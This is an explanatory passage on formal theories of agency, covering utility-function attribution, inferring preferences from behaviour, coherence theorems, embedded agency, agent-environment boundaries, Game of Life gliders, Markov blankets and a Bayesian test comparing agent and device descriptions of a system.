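Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, like the definition of AIXI, has no cut-off between agents and other systems, since even a system that does nothing gets a score. They took the agent, the environment and the goal as given rather than looking for a cut-off, and argued that the intelligence of something with no objective would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. To use their framework to describe a system, one would have to infer its reward from its behaviour, as Orseau and colleagues do when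 they compare agents with devices.

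## Why a utility function can be found for any behaviour

A descriptive theory could ask whether a system does as well as possible by some goal of its own, instead of scoring it on goals that someone else has set. On this proposal, a system is an agent if it maximises some utility function. Economists reason similarly when they infer people's preferences from their purchases. But every system maximises some utility function, so the proposal can't separate agents from other systems.

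### A utility function copied from the policy

A *deterministic* policy prescribes a single action after each history. For any such policy, we can define a utility function that gives 1 at each step where the system takes the prescribed action and 0 otherwise. Over ten steps, a system that follows the policy gets 10, the highest possible total. A system that would act differently after even one history that could arise gets less than 10 on average. So the policy is uniquely optimal for this utility function.

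For the heater controller that heats only after a cold reading, this utility function gives the history (off, cold), (on, cold), (on, warm) 3 out of 3. A badly wired controller that heats warm rooms and not cold ones also gets the maximum score from the utility function copied from its own policy.

The construction needs a small change if an action can end the sequence. Suppose a moth's policy is to fly into a flame at step 3. It gets 3 points and dies, while a moth that stays away from the flame misses one point but can collect another at every later step. To make the policy optimal, we give 0 at every step after a moth first departs from it.

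A falling stone also qualifies. If we say that it could either fall or hover, its policy is to fall whatever happens, and it maximises the utility function that gives 1 for every step spent falling. If we say that it can only fall, then it has only one possible policy, which is optimal for every utility function. The argument against the proposal is therefore:

1. For every deterministic policy, there is a utility function that the policy maximises.
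2. A falling stone has a deterministic policy.
3. A falling stone is not an agent.
4. So a system can maximise a utility function without being an agent.

The first premise is a mathematical fact. The second is hard to deny once we have chosen the stone's inputs and outputs, and few people would reject the third. Abel and colleagues give similar examples, including a rock whose goal is to convince all observers that it is a rock.

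They also mention an even simpler utility function, in which the reward is always zero, and trace it to Stuart Russell (1998) and to Andrew Ng and Russell (2000). Every policy then gets the same total, so every policy is optimal. This includes policies that toss coins, which the copied utility function doesn't cover.

Attributing either utility function to a system is trivial, because the zero reward predicts nothing about any system and the copied utility function predicts only the behaviour we copied into it.

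### Attributing beliefs as well as a goal

McGregor and colleagues examined whether beliefs and a goal together are harder to attribute to a stone than a goal alone. They used a mathematical framework inspired by Dennett's intentional stance, and McGregor, timorl and Virgo's *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) gives the proofs. In this framework, an observer knows a system's entire policy but nothing about its insides, and asks which combinations of beliefs and goal would make that policy optimal.

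They represent the system as a *transducer*, which produces an action with some probability, receives a sensor reading, and then becomes a new transducer that represents its behaviour from then on. A transducer contains the same information as a policy but makes it easier to follow how the system changes as its history grows.

A *teleo-environment* is a transducer that takes in the system's actions and, at each step, produces the system's readings and a signal of success or failure that the system can't see. The rule for the readings represents what the system believes about its surroundings, and the rule for success represents its goal. Neither rule has to match the real surroundings, so an observer may say that a system believes it lives in a world quite unlike this one.

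A policy is optimal for a teleo-environment if no other policy has a higher probability of at least one success. Successes after the first don't count, so a policy that is certain to succeed once is better than one with a 0.9 chance of succeeding a hundred times.

Every system is optimal for some teleo-environment, though possibly a trivial one. In the *doom environment*, every policy has zero chance of success, so every policy is optimal, just as with the zero reward.

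A stricter condition requires the policy to be the only optimal one, so that the beliefs and goal determine what the system will do. McGregor and colleagues call such a policy *specifiable*. They proved that the specifiable policies are exactly the deterministic ones.

McGregor and colleagues show that every deterministic policy is specifiable by constructing a teleo-environment that tests for that policy. As long as the system takes the prescribed actions, each step brings a random reading and a 3/4 chance of success. The first wrong action puts the system in the doom environment permanently. A system with the right policy fails at all of the first $n$ steps with probability $(1/4)^n$, which shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, so it eventually succeeds with probability 1. Any other policy might take a wrong action before its first success, so its probability of success is less than 1.

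Suppose we test for the heater controller's policy, with cold and warm readings equally likely whatever the controller does. A rival that always leaves the heater off agrees with the controller until the first cold reading, and goes wrong at the next step. It goes wrong at step $k$ with probability $(1/2)^{k-1}$. The wrong action comes too late to affect the success signal at that same step, so the chance of having had no success by then is $(1/4)^k$. The rival therefore fails for ever with probability

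$$\sum_{k=2}^{\infty}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k-1}\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{k}=\tfrac{1}{28}$$

The controller succeeds with probability 1 and the rival with probability 27/28, so the controller does better, if only slightly.

Any success probability strictly between 0 and 1 would work in place of 3/4. If success were certain at the first step, nothing the system did afterwards would matter, and many policies would be optimal. Every reading must also be possible, because the system's response to an impossible reading would not affect its expected utility.

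A randomising policy is never uniquely optimal, because its expected performance is an average over the options it randomises between. Suppose a system tosses a fair coin to choose between two buttons. If one button succeeds with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4, tossing the coin succeeds with probability 0.5, so always pressing the better button is an improvement. If both succeed with probability 0.5, tossing the coin is optimal, but so is always pressing the same button.

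This can change if we compare the system only with others that share its limitations. In a version of the absent-minded driver problem from decision theory, a driver must leave the motorway at the second of many identical exits but can't remember whether any have gone by. A driver who always turns off leaves at the first exit, and one who never turns off stays on the motorway, so both fail. A driver who turns off with probability $p$ at each exit succeeds with probability $p(1-p)$, which is highest when $p=1/2$, where it equals 1/4. The driver who tosses a fair coin at each exit is therefore uniquely optimal among drivers with no memory.

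McGregor and colleagues suspect that limits of this sort may help to separate good attributions from trivial ones. But limiting the rival policies can't by itself exclude the stone, because a policy that does better than all others also does better than any selection of them. An observer would also have to limit the beliefs and goals that a system may have.

Requiring the beliefs to change sensibly over time doesn't exclude the stone either. If a policy is optimal for some teleo-environment, then after each action and reading, the rest of the policy is optimal for an updated teleo-environment. The update follows Bayes' rule, with the extra assumption that no success has happened yet.

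That assumption can make a large difference. McGregor and colleagues imagine a system whose first step probably brings success, say with probability 0.9, but which can't tell whether it has succeeded. After a success, it would need action A to succeed again, and after a failure, it needs action B to succeed at all. It should take action B even though it has probably succeeded already, because it would gain nothing from a second success.

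This theorem applies to every optimal policy, so an observer can describe even a stone as revising its beliefs in this way. McGregor and colleagues call their result on specifiable policies "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for attempts to recognise agents by their behaviour alone. They also acknowledge that their framework can't rank one attribution above another. An observer can always say that a system believes it must act exactly as it does or fail for ever, but they doubt that this often helps explain a real agent. Saying that Dennett's lectern wants to stay where it is has the same problem.

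### Goals and mistakes

These attributions treat the system as perfectly rational. People make mistakes, so an observer may want to say that someone has a goal but pursues it badly. The observer then has to infer from the same behaviour both the goal and how well the person pursues it.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide a person's policy into a reward function and a *planner*. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, and contains all the person's rationality and biases. A planner and a reward function fit the person if the planner turns that reward function into the person's policy. The observer already knows the whole policy, so watching the person for longer adds no information.

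Suppose a gardener waters dry soil and leaves wet soil alone. Here are two reward functions for her:

| Soil | Action | Reward | Reversed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Water | 1 | −1 |
| Dry | Leave | 0 | 0 |
| Wet | Water | 0 | 0 |
| Wet | Leave | 1 | −1 |

Her behaviour fits the ordinary reward if her planner chooses the action with the highest reward, and fits the reversed reward equally well if her planner chooses the action with the lowest. Both descriptions predict the same actions, but they have different implications for how to help her. A neighbour who accepted the ordinary reward would water her dry soil while she was away, and one who accepted the reversed reward would leave it dry.

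We could also give the gardener a reward of zero for everything and a planner that waters dry soil and leaves wet soil alone, whatever the reward. This is close to describing her as a device. Her behaviour is therefore consistent with always doing what she wants, always doing the opposite, and wanting nothing.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that choosing the simplest description, measured by the length of its shortest program, doesn't solve the problem if the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. Suppose the simplest planner and reward that fit the gardener take 1,000 bits together. A program can apply one to the other to get her policy, which might bring the total to 1,020 bits. It can then turn the policy into any of the three descriptions above, perhaps for another 20 bits. All three are then within 40 bits of the simplest.

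Reversing both the planner and the reward in any more sensible description gives another description of the same behaviour. The reversal adds only a few bits, so we can't use simplicity to tell whether someone wants a thing or wants to avoid it.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a description most people would accept is much more complicated than the three above. For example, it would have to include how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about what counts as rational, and we can't tell from the policy who is right. This part of the argument is a conjecture, but the problem of the reversed reward doesn't depend on it.

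If an observer could assume that people always act optimally, watching them in enough different environments would remove much of the uncertainty about what they value. Without that assumption, more environments need not help. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers rewards from behaviour, often make the weaker assumption that people choose each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Under this assumption, someone who accepts a cigarette nine times out of ten values smoking about 2.2 more than refusing, since $e^{2.2}$ is about 9. This answer is definite, but it is wrong for a smoker who is trying to stop.

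People nevertheless judge each other's motives and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They think people can't have learned these assumptions from observation alone.

### Coherence theorems

The same issue came up in a debate about whether advanced AI systems will have goals. A *coherence theorem* says that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions can be represented as maximising expected utility. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (VNM), is about preferences between gambles.

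One argument for the conditions is that people who violate them can lose money for nothing. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each improvement. Starting with an apple, they will pay to swap it for a cherry, then for a banana, and then for an apple, which leaves them where they started but three pence poorer.

A very capable AI system would presumably avoid such losses. Some people concluded that it would therefore be goal-directed. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) defines goal-directed behaviour as "consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely". Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the theorems don't imply that a system will behave this way. His argument, which Ronny Fernandez sets out in *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply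 goal directed behavior*, is the argument about the stone applied to AI. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function doesn't make a system's behaviour goal-directed.

Even the fruit trader might be coherent. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that an agent with any history of behaviour could have a utility function that rates that history above all others. The trader may enjoy trading in circles and think it worth three pence. We can call the trades a mistake only if we already know that the trader cares about fruit and money but not about the trading itself.

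The theorem takes the agent's preferences as given, but a descriptive theory has to find them. McGregor and colleagues note that we can't infer a person's preferences from their choices without knowing their beliefs, or their beliefs without knowing their preferences. Someone who takes an umbrella may expect rain and want to stay dry, or expect sun and want shade.

Fernandez accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound, but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Grace also accepts that coherence is compatible with any behaviour, but replies that it could still make goal-directed behaviour more likely. For example, training that rewards an AI system for results will tend to remove a habit of wasting resources on circular trades.

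This may well be right about the systems people will build, but it depends on how people build them as well as on the theorem. It also leaves the descriptive question open. If most systems from a certain kind of training turn out to be goal-directed, the next one probably will be too, but we still need to know what makes any of them goal-directed.

Another post, *There are no coherence theorems*, disputes that any theorem shows an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid choosing options that are worse by its own preferences. Part of the dispute is about *completeness*, the condition that, given any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A commenter objected that the post needed a stronger case against completeness. The answer matters for predicting what advanced AI systems will be like, but the proposed test for agents fails either way, because the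 stone still maximises a utility function.

### Allowing fewer utility functions

The obvious repair is to restrict which utility functions observers can choose. For example, utility could depend only on outcomes, such as whether the room is warm, and not on the system's actions. This excludes the utility function copied from the policy, and some policies then fail the test.

In the heater controller's simple environment, a warm reading is more likely when the heater is on. If each reading has a fixed utility and warm readings are worth more than cold ones, the only optimal policy is to leave the heater on. If they are worth less, it is to leave the heater off, and if both are worth the same, every policy is optimal. So no utility function of this kind makes a thermostat uniquely optimal, but one that values warm readings more makes a heater that is stuck on uniquely optimal.

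The thermostat might do better if we recorded the temperature as too cold, comfortable or too hot, and gave comfortable the highest utility. So the result depends on which outcomes the observer chooses to record. If they include a log of the system's actions, the utility function can again be copied from its behaviour. Restricting utility to outcomes also excludes some real goals, such as wanting to climb a mountain on foot rather than just be at the top.

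Requiring the utility function to depend only on outcomes doesn't exclude a falling stone. The stone's position is an outcome, so a utility function can assign higher values to lower positions. If the stone could either fall or hover, falling would maximise that function.

Restricting the utility function also achieves little if the observer can still choose the beliefs. In McGregor and colleagues' test for a policy, the goal is only to succeed at least once, and the belief that any wrong action leads to doom makes the test trivial. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior gives AIXI the same kind of belief while leaving the rewards unchanged. Work on inverse reinforcement learning generally avoids this by assuming that the observer has information about the environment and that the person being observed acts on a correct understanding of it. These assumptions are often reasonable for people in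 familiar surroundings, but they mean that the observer has supplied the beliefs.

Another fix is to penalise complex utility functions. A utility function copied from AlphaGo's policy network would be about as long as the network, while "win the game" is short. But the stone's utility function is short too, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows that a short description can still reverse the goal. Orseau and colleagues therefore compare the best description of a system as an agent with the best description of it as a device. The observer has to supply the language used to measure description length and a list of the devices to consider.

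A different approach is to change the conditions and see whether the system still succeeds. A bacterium moved to a new position can start looking for food again from there, but a rock pushed out of a pipe won't go back to block it. We have to define success separately from the system's actions, because otherwise the rock passes again by doing what its policy prescribes in every condition.

The observer must also decide which changes are fair. A thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees after someone opens a window, but if someone holds a candle under its sensor, it will switch the heater off and let the room go cold. If its goal is to keep the room warm, it has failed, but if its goal is to keep its sensor at 20 degrees, it is doing the best it can.

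## Where the agent ends and the world begins

To say whether a thermostat has achieved its goal, an observer must first decide which parts are the thermostat. It might be the box on the wall, which sends out an electrical signal, or the box and the boiler together, which send out heat. This question doesn't arise for AIXI, because Hutter's equation starts with a list of possible actions and observations. A descriptive theory needs a way to determine that list.

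### Agents inside their environment

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two characters, Alexei, who is playing a video game, and Emmy, who is playing real life. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy is part of the world, so she can't hold a complete model of it. She is made of the same kind of material as everything else, so the world can change how she thinks. The paper calls agents like Alexei *dualistic* and agents like Emmy *embedded*. AIXI is dualistic. It considers only computable environments and is itself uncomputable, so none of the environments it considers could contain it.

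Even choosing an action is harder to define for Emmy. Alexei can treat the game as a function from button presses to pictures and ask which presses give the best result. Emmy's action is itself a fact about the world, and she will take only one, so she needs some way to work out what would have followed from the others.

Demski and Garrabrant show how this can go wrong with a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. Their agent knows its own program and searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. Suppose it proved the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". It would then take the $5, which would make the first half true. The second half would also be true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement counts as true when its condition is false. So a proof of the statement would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem,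 a system of logic that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. An agent that searches for long enough therefore finds the proof and takes the $5. Searching for short proofs first avoids the error here, but not in general, because misleading proofs can also be short.

It may also be unclear how much of the world the agent controls. If two robots run the same program and have had the same experiences, they will do the same thing. Demski and Garrabrant point out that one robot might think it controls both robots' actions or only its own, depending on where it draws the boundary around itself.

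### An agent computed by its environment

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, put the agent inside its environment in two steps, first storing its program and memory there. At each time step the agent proposes its next program, and the environment decides what that program will be. The agent can now die, and an environment can treat it differently depending on its code. For any agent, there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1.

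A separate machine still runs the agent's program, however, and it may be far more powerful than anything in the environment. So Orseau and Ring then let the environment do the agent's computing as well. Write $\pi_t$ for the contents of the agent's part of the world at step $t$, $\rho$ for the probabilities that govern the world, $u$ for the utility function and $\gamma_t$ for the weight of step $t$. The best agent is the starting program $\pi_1$, of at most $l$ bits, with the highest value $V(\pi_1)$, where

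$$V(\pi_{1:t-1})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{1:t-1})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr]$$

AIXI's equation has a maximum at every step because the agent keeps choosing. This equation has one maximum, over the starting program, and only sums after that. Whoever writes the program makes the only choice in the model, and the world determines what happens afterwards. The limit $l$ represents how much code the programmers are willing to write.

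Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. The starting program is a square of cells, part of which is the agent's "heart", and the utility is 1 for every step on which the heart keeps its pattern. Suppose one square's heart lasts exactly 10 steps, and another's has an equal chance of lasting 1 step or 30. If all steps count equally, the second square is better, because its heart lasts 15.5 steps on average.

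Once the agent and the world begin to interact, the boundary between them may blur or disappear. Orseau and Ring suggest that $\pi_t$ is then a window onto whatever part of the world the utility function evaluates, which could be all of it. They list "where is the boundary between the agent and its environment?" among the questions their framework makes it possible to discuss, but they do not answer it. Their equation ranks starting programs by a supplied utility function, so it is still a normative theory. An observer can't use it to identify which patterns already on the grid are agents.

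### Predicting actions and observations together

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that Orseau and Ring's most extreme model makes enough assumptions to be useful. They study a smaller change to AIXI, called *joint AIXI*. AIXI's hypotheses predict only what the agent will observe, while joint AIXI's predict the whole history, including the agent's actions. The agent therefore treats its own behaviour as something the laws of the world might explain.

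Joint AIXI therefore treats its own actions as evidence. Suppose it has two hypotheses with equal weight. On one, it will take an umbrella with probability 0.9 and rain is certain. On the other, it will take an umbrella with probability 0.1 and the day will be dry. The probability of rain is then 0.9 given that it takes the umbrella and 0.1 given that it doesn't. If it dislikes rain, it has a reason to leave the umbrella at home. AIXI would give rain a probability of 0.5 in either case, because choosing an action doesn't change the weights of its hypotheses.

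People had usually assumed, without proof, that joint AIXI would fail. Wyeth and Hutter tested it on a simple environment in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. They proved that for some endless sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's predictions assign to the whole record of rewards shrinks to zero. This can't happen to AIXI, because the rule "the reward equals the action" is one of its hypotheses and has a fixed positive weight.

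The result concerns the worst possible sequence of actions, which no computer could generate. Wyeth and Hutter considered the worst case because the agent's actions are harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so it isn't guaranteed to predict them. But joint AIXI might never choose that sequence, and nobody has shown whether it behaves well when it follows its own policy.

Wyeth and Hutter also proved that if we rescale the universal prior so that its probabilities for the next symbol always add up to 1, joint AIXI's predictions of the next observation approach certainty in any deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. Whether anything similar holds for random environments is an open problem, and they think it unlikely.

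They are more enthusiastic about *reflective AIXI*, developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its hypotheses can consult a special oracle, which makes them as powerful as the agent, so the agent can predict its own behaviour. Unlike Emmy, reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power.

The definition of joint AIXI specifies which symbols are its actions and which are its observations, and the two alternate in the record. An observer looking at a bacterium has no such record and must decide what to write down as its actions and observations.

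### Moving the boundary

Where an observer draws the boundary between agent and environment can affect their conclusions. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows that several standard quantities in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, depend on the boundary.

One of his examples is a program that learns to play Atari games. It shrinks each picture of the screen before passing it to a neural network. We can regard the shrinking as part of the game or as part of the player. We could likewise assign the network's first layer to the game and say that the player observes that layer's output. The program runs the same way in each case, but the *value function*, which gives the expected future reward for each thing the player might observe, is different.

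Jiang gives a minimal example with two equally likely situations, A and B. The only available action gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. If the boundary lets the learner tell A and B apart, the correct values are 1 and 0. If the difference is lost before it reaches the learner, there is a single situation with a value of 0.5. A learner that can only answer 0.5 is exactly right under the second description and wrong under the first. A standard theorem guarantees this learner an expected reward of at least 0.5 under the second description but only at least −0.5 under the first, which is uninformative because no reward is below 0.

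The best policy can change as well. In a version of another of Jiang's examples, a player chooses between a fair coin and one that lands heads nine times in ten, somebody tosses it, and the player earns 1 for naming the side it lands on. A player who can't see the result should pick the biased coin and say "heads", for an expected reward of 0.9. A player who can see it earns 1 with either coin and has no reason to prefer the biased one, so copying this player wouldn't help one who can't see the result.

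In a computer game, the coin is a *pseudorandom number generator*, a program whose output looks random but follows from numbers stored in memory. Some expert programs plan by copying the game's entire memory and trying out moves on the copy. If the copy includes the generator's state, it produces the same tosses as the real game will, so the expert can choose moves to fit tosses that haven't happened yet. A learner given only the screen may then learn nothing useful from the expert's moves. Jiang notes that researchers had trained networks to imitate experts of this kind.

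Moving the boundary doesn't change the average reward that a given policy earns from the start of the game, but it does change the most that any policy could earn. Someone who picks the fair coin is therefore playing perfectly on one description and badly on the other. If a theory identified agents by how well they pursue a goal, its results would also depend on where the boundary is drawn.

The same difficulty arises when a system uses a coin to make decisions. McGregor and colleagues proved that a policy can be uniquely optimal for some beliefs and goal exactly when it is deterministic. Suppose a robot tosses a coin to decide which way to turn. If the coin is part of the robot, the robot's policy is random, so it can't be uniquely optimal for any beliefs and goal. If the coin is part of the environment, the robot observes the toss and responds in a fixed way, so its policy is deterministic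 and is uniquely optimal for some beliefs and goal.

### Gliders

Finding a boundary is easier to study in a world whose laws we know completely. In the Game of Life, a cellular automaton invented by John Conway, every cell is on or off. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. A *glider* is a small pattern that recreates itself one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. The same rules apply to every cell, whether or not it is part of a glider.

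Randall Beer has long studied what makes a glider a separate thing. A glider always has five cells on, but in *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, Beer (2020) also counts 17 surrounding cells that are off as part of it, because switching one of them on could change what happens next. A glider has two shapes, each with a mirror image, and each of these can face four directions, which gives 16 forms.

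Beer's approach comes from *autopoiesis*, a theory of life by the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. They held that a living system is a network of processes that produces the components it needs to keep going, as well as its own boundary. For example, most chemical reactions in a cell depend on molecules that other reactions in the cell produce.

Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul (2024), in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, apply this idea to the glider in stages:

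1. They treat each change to a cell as a process. A process may switch a cell on, switch it off, or leave it as it was, and it depends on the cells around it.
2. They record which processes make others possible at the next step. At the glider's edge, where some neighbouring cells belong to the outside world, they allow for every value those cells might have. This gives 352 processes and 5,912 links between them.
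3. They look for the closed part of the network. In 32 of the processes, the result supports nothing further in the glider. These are waste, which the glider leaves behind as it moves.
4. They work out which surroundings the glider can survive, and what form it takes next in each.

The last stage covers a region of 78 cells, containing the glider and two layers of surroundings. The glider survives the next step in only about one in 790 of the possible arrangements of this region with a glider in the middle. The count gives every arrangement equal weight, so it doesn't show how long gliders usually last, and a glider in empty space can go on indefinitely.

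The same analysis defines what a glider can perceive. In *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, Beer divided disturbances into those that destroy the glider and those it survives, then mapped its reaction to each survivable one. In this sense, a glider can't perceive the difference between two surroundings that lead to the same next form.

This boundary depends much more on the dynamics than one an observer draws by eye. But the analysis started with a glider that people had already noticed and traced the processes in it. Beer and colleagues also acknowledge that the result depends partly on the observer. They count a glider as destroyed if anything disrupts its organisation, even if it reassembles at the next step, and a more lenient rule would move the boundary between life and death. They don't yet know how to extend the method to a continuous world, where there is no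 list of separate processes to connect.

### Markov blankets

Another approach looks for boundaries in the probabilities. A set of variables $b$ is a *Markov blanket* between some internal variables $i$ and external variables $e$ if

$$p(i,e\mid b)=p(i\mid b)\,p(e\mid b)$$

Once we know the state of the blanket, learning about the outside gives us no further information about the inside, and vice versa. A thermostat's blanket might consist of the sensor reading, which carries influence inwards, and the position of the switch, which carries it outwards. In 2013, the neuroscientist Karl Friston used such blankets to mark off a living organism from its surroundings.

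But blankets are very common. Suppose ten people pass a yes-or-no message down a line, and each has a one in ten chance of mishearing it. Once we know what the fifth person heard, also knowing what the third heard doesn't help us predict what the seventh heard. So the fifth person is a blanket between the people before and the people after, as is anyone else in the middle of the line. Nobody thinks that having this blanket makes the last five people an organism.

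The Game of Life has a similar problem if we consider only the next step. The next state of any three-by-three block depends only on the block and the ring of 16 cells around it. This holds whether the block contains a glider or empty space.

A defender of blankets can reply that a system needs a blanket to be a separate thing, but that having one isn't enough to make it an agent. The whispering line is then no objection. Moving systems are a harder case, because a blanket separates sets of variables, and a moving system may not keep the same ones. If the variables are the cells of the grid, a glider soon leaves all its original cells behind. We could instead use variables that travel with the system, such as the positions of particular molecules, but a bacterium constantly exchanges molecules with its surroundings. Biehl, Ikegami and Polani argue in *Towards information based spatiotemporal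 patterns as a foundation for agent representation* that any representation of agents must allow for both movement and metabolism.

We could also look for a new blanket at every step, but then we need a rule for deciding which blanket at the next step belongs to the same system. Martin Biehl acknowledges in his thesis, *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, that the answer is often obvious, but usually not when similar structures collide. If two gliders meet and one comes out, for example, it is unclear whether it is one of the original two. Biehl applies this criticism to Friston's approach "at least in its current formulation", so a version with a rule for identity over time might avoid it.

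### Patterns in space and time

Biehl looks for patterns that already extend through time, so he doesn't need to match up successive moments. He works with a *multivariate Markov chain*, a collection of variables that change in steps, where the probabilities for the next step depend only on the present values. The Game of Life is an example in which every probability is 0 or 1.

A *pattern* fixes the values of some variables at some times, such as "cell 3 is on at step 1 and cell 4 is on at step 2". Biehl wants to know which patterns are *entities*, his word for things that might turn out to be agents. He argues that the definition must allow for everything that known agents do, so entities must be able to extend over space and time and to occupy different variables at different times. It must also be possible for an entity to have been different, or absent, if the world had started differently.

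The idea behind his measure is that every part of an entity makes the other parts more probable. If we find half a cat, the other half is probably nearby. Take a pattern $x$ and a division $D$ of it into two or more blocks $b$. The *specific local integration* compares the probability of the whole pattern with what it would be if the blocks were independent:

$$\mathrm{SLI}_D(x)=\log_2\frac{p(x)}{\prod_{b\in D}p(x_b)}$$

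The *complete local integration* is the lowest value that this takes for any division. If it is positive, the pattern is an entity.

One of the thesis's examples has two variables that never change or affect each other over its three steps. They are like two lamps, each equally likely to be on or off at the start.

| Pattern | Probability | Complete local integration |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp 1 on at steps 1 and 2 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
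| Lamps 1 and 2 both on at step 1 | 1/4 | 0 bits |
| Lamps 1 and 2 both on at steps 1 and 2 | 1/4 | 0 bits |
| Lamp 1 on at steps 1 and 3 | 1/2 | 1 bit |

In the first row, each half has probability 1/2. If the halves were independent, the pattern would have probability 1/4. Its true probability is twice that, which gives 1 bit. The third row shows why we need the lowest value. Dividing that pattern into four separate readings gives 2 bits, but dividing it by lamp gives 0, because the lamps are independent. So the measure counts a lamp over time as one thing, but not the two lamps together.

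The last row is odder because its entity has a gap at step 2. A lamp that stays on for all three steps produces four overlapping entities, one for each pair of steps and one for all three. The result also depends on the starting probabilities. If the lamps always started in the same state, "both on at step 1" would have a probability of 1/2 and become an entity. If lamp 1 were certain to start on, no part of it could make another part more probable, so it would not be an entity.

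The measure also takes a lot of computation, because the 22 cells of a glider at a single moment can be divided in about $4.5\times10^{15}$ ways.

Biehl then defines action and perception for entities. An entity acts at a given step if a different entity could have occurred in the same surroundings and would have continued differently, so nothing outside the entity could have revealed what it would do next. This definition seems too broad. A lamp that stays on counts as acting, because another lamp in the same surroundings could have been off. Biehl acknowledges that one of the actions he found in his small examples casts doubt on the motivation for the definition.

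He defines perception by grouping together surroundings that give the same probabilities to what the entity does next. If two concentrations of food make a bacterium equally likely to turn, it doesn't perceive the difference between them. The definition gives a unique answer only if two different entities with the same past can't occur together. The lamp breaks this condition, because "on at steps 1 and 2" and "on at all three steps" have the same past and can occur together. The observer then has to choose which entities to include, and different choices can give different perceptions.

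### Supplying, searching for or deriving a boundary

The simplest option for a descriptive theory is to let the observer choose the boundary, as Orseau and colleagues and McGregor and colleagues do. This is reasonable when people agree about what they are looking at, but some disputes about agency may be disputes about the boundary. AlphaGo's policy network has fixed weights and won't change its play however often it loses. If we draw the boundary to include the program that trained the network, the system does change its play when it loses. Two people could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether "AlphaGo" learns from its mistakes. Some researchers go further and conclude that agency itself is relative to the choice of boundary.

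A theory could instead test every boundary for agency and keep those that score high. Beer's 78-cell region has about $3\times10^{23}$ subsets at a single moment, so if even one in a million passed the test by chance, there would be about $3\times10^{17}$ false agents. The scores must also be comparable across boundaries, but Jiang's example shows that the standard for perfect play can change when the boundary moves. The search would also need a rule for near-duplicates, since a boundary around a person and one that also includes the person's hat contain systems with much the same goals.

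Beer and Biehl derive the boundary from the dynamics, which leaves the observer with fewer decisions. The observer must still choose which variables describe the world, and either how much disruption a system can survive or the probabilities of the world's initial states. These choices apply to the whole world rather than to one object singled out by the observer, so they are less likely to settle in advance whether something is an agent.

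A derived boundary also doesn't have to be enough on its own to identify an agent. Biehl's thesis notes that soap bubbles would qualify as entities, since part of a bubble makes the rest more probable, and it does not define goal pursuit. It uses entities to establish which actions and perceptions belong to the same thing over time, which an observer needs to know before asking whether they serve a goal.

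## Agent or device: comparing two descriptions of the same behaviour

Once an observer has decided what a system's inputs and outputs are, some goal will always fit its behaviour. Orseau and colleagues therefore ask whether a goal predicts the behaviour better than a plain rule does. Describing a system as a *device* means giving a rule for what it does after each input, such as "on after a cold reading, off after a warm one" for a heater controller. Describing it as an *agent* means naming the function it optimises, such as "keep the room warm" for the same controller.

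The device and agent descriptions are meant to formalise Dennett's physical and intentional stances, respectively. The device description is arguably closer to his design stance, since "turn when there is a wall ahead" describes how a thing works without mentioning physics.

### Two mixtures and Bayes' rule

The observer starts with a list of possible devices. Each device $d$ is a policy with a weight $w_d$, and the weights add up to 1. If the system has received observations $o_{1:T}$ over $T$ steps, the device description gives its actions $a_{1:T}$ the probability

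$$M_d(a_{1:T}\mid o_{1:T})=\sum_{d}w_d\,d(a_{1:T}\mid o_{1:T})$$

The agent description is a similar mixture, but over utility functions. If $\pi_u$ is the policy of an agent with utility function $u$, then

$$M_g(a_{1:T}\mid o_{1:T})=\sum_{u}w_u\,\pi_u(a_{1:T}\mid o_{1:T})$$

Orseau and colleagues give the two descriptions a probability of 1/2 each before any evidence arrives. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is an agent is then

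$$P(\text{agent}\mid a_{1:T},o_{1:T})=\frac{M_g}{M_d+M_g}$$

If the goals together gave the behaviour a probability of 0.03 and the devices gave it 0.01, this would be 0.75.

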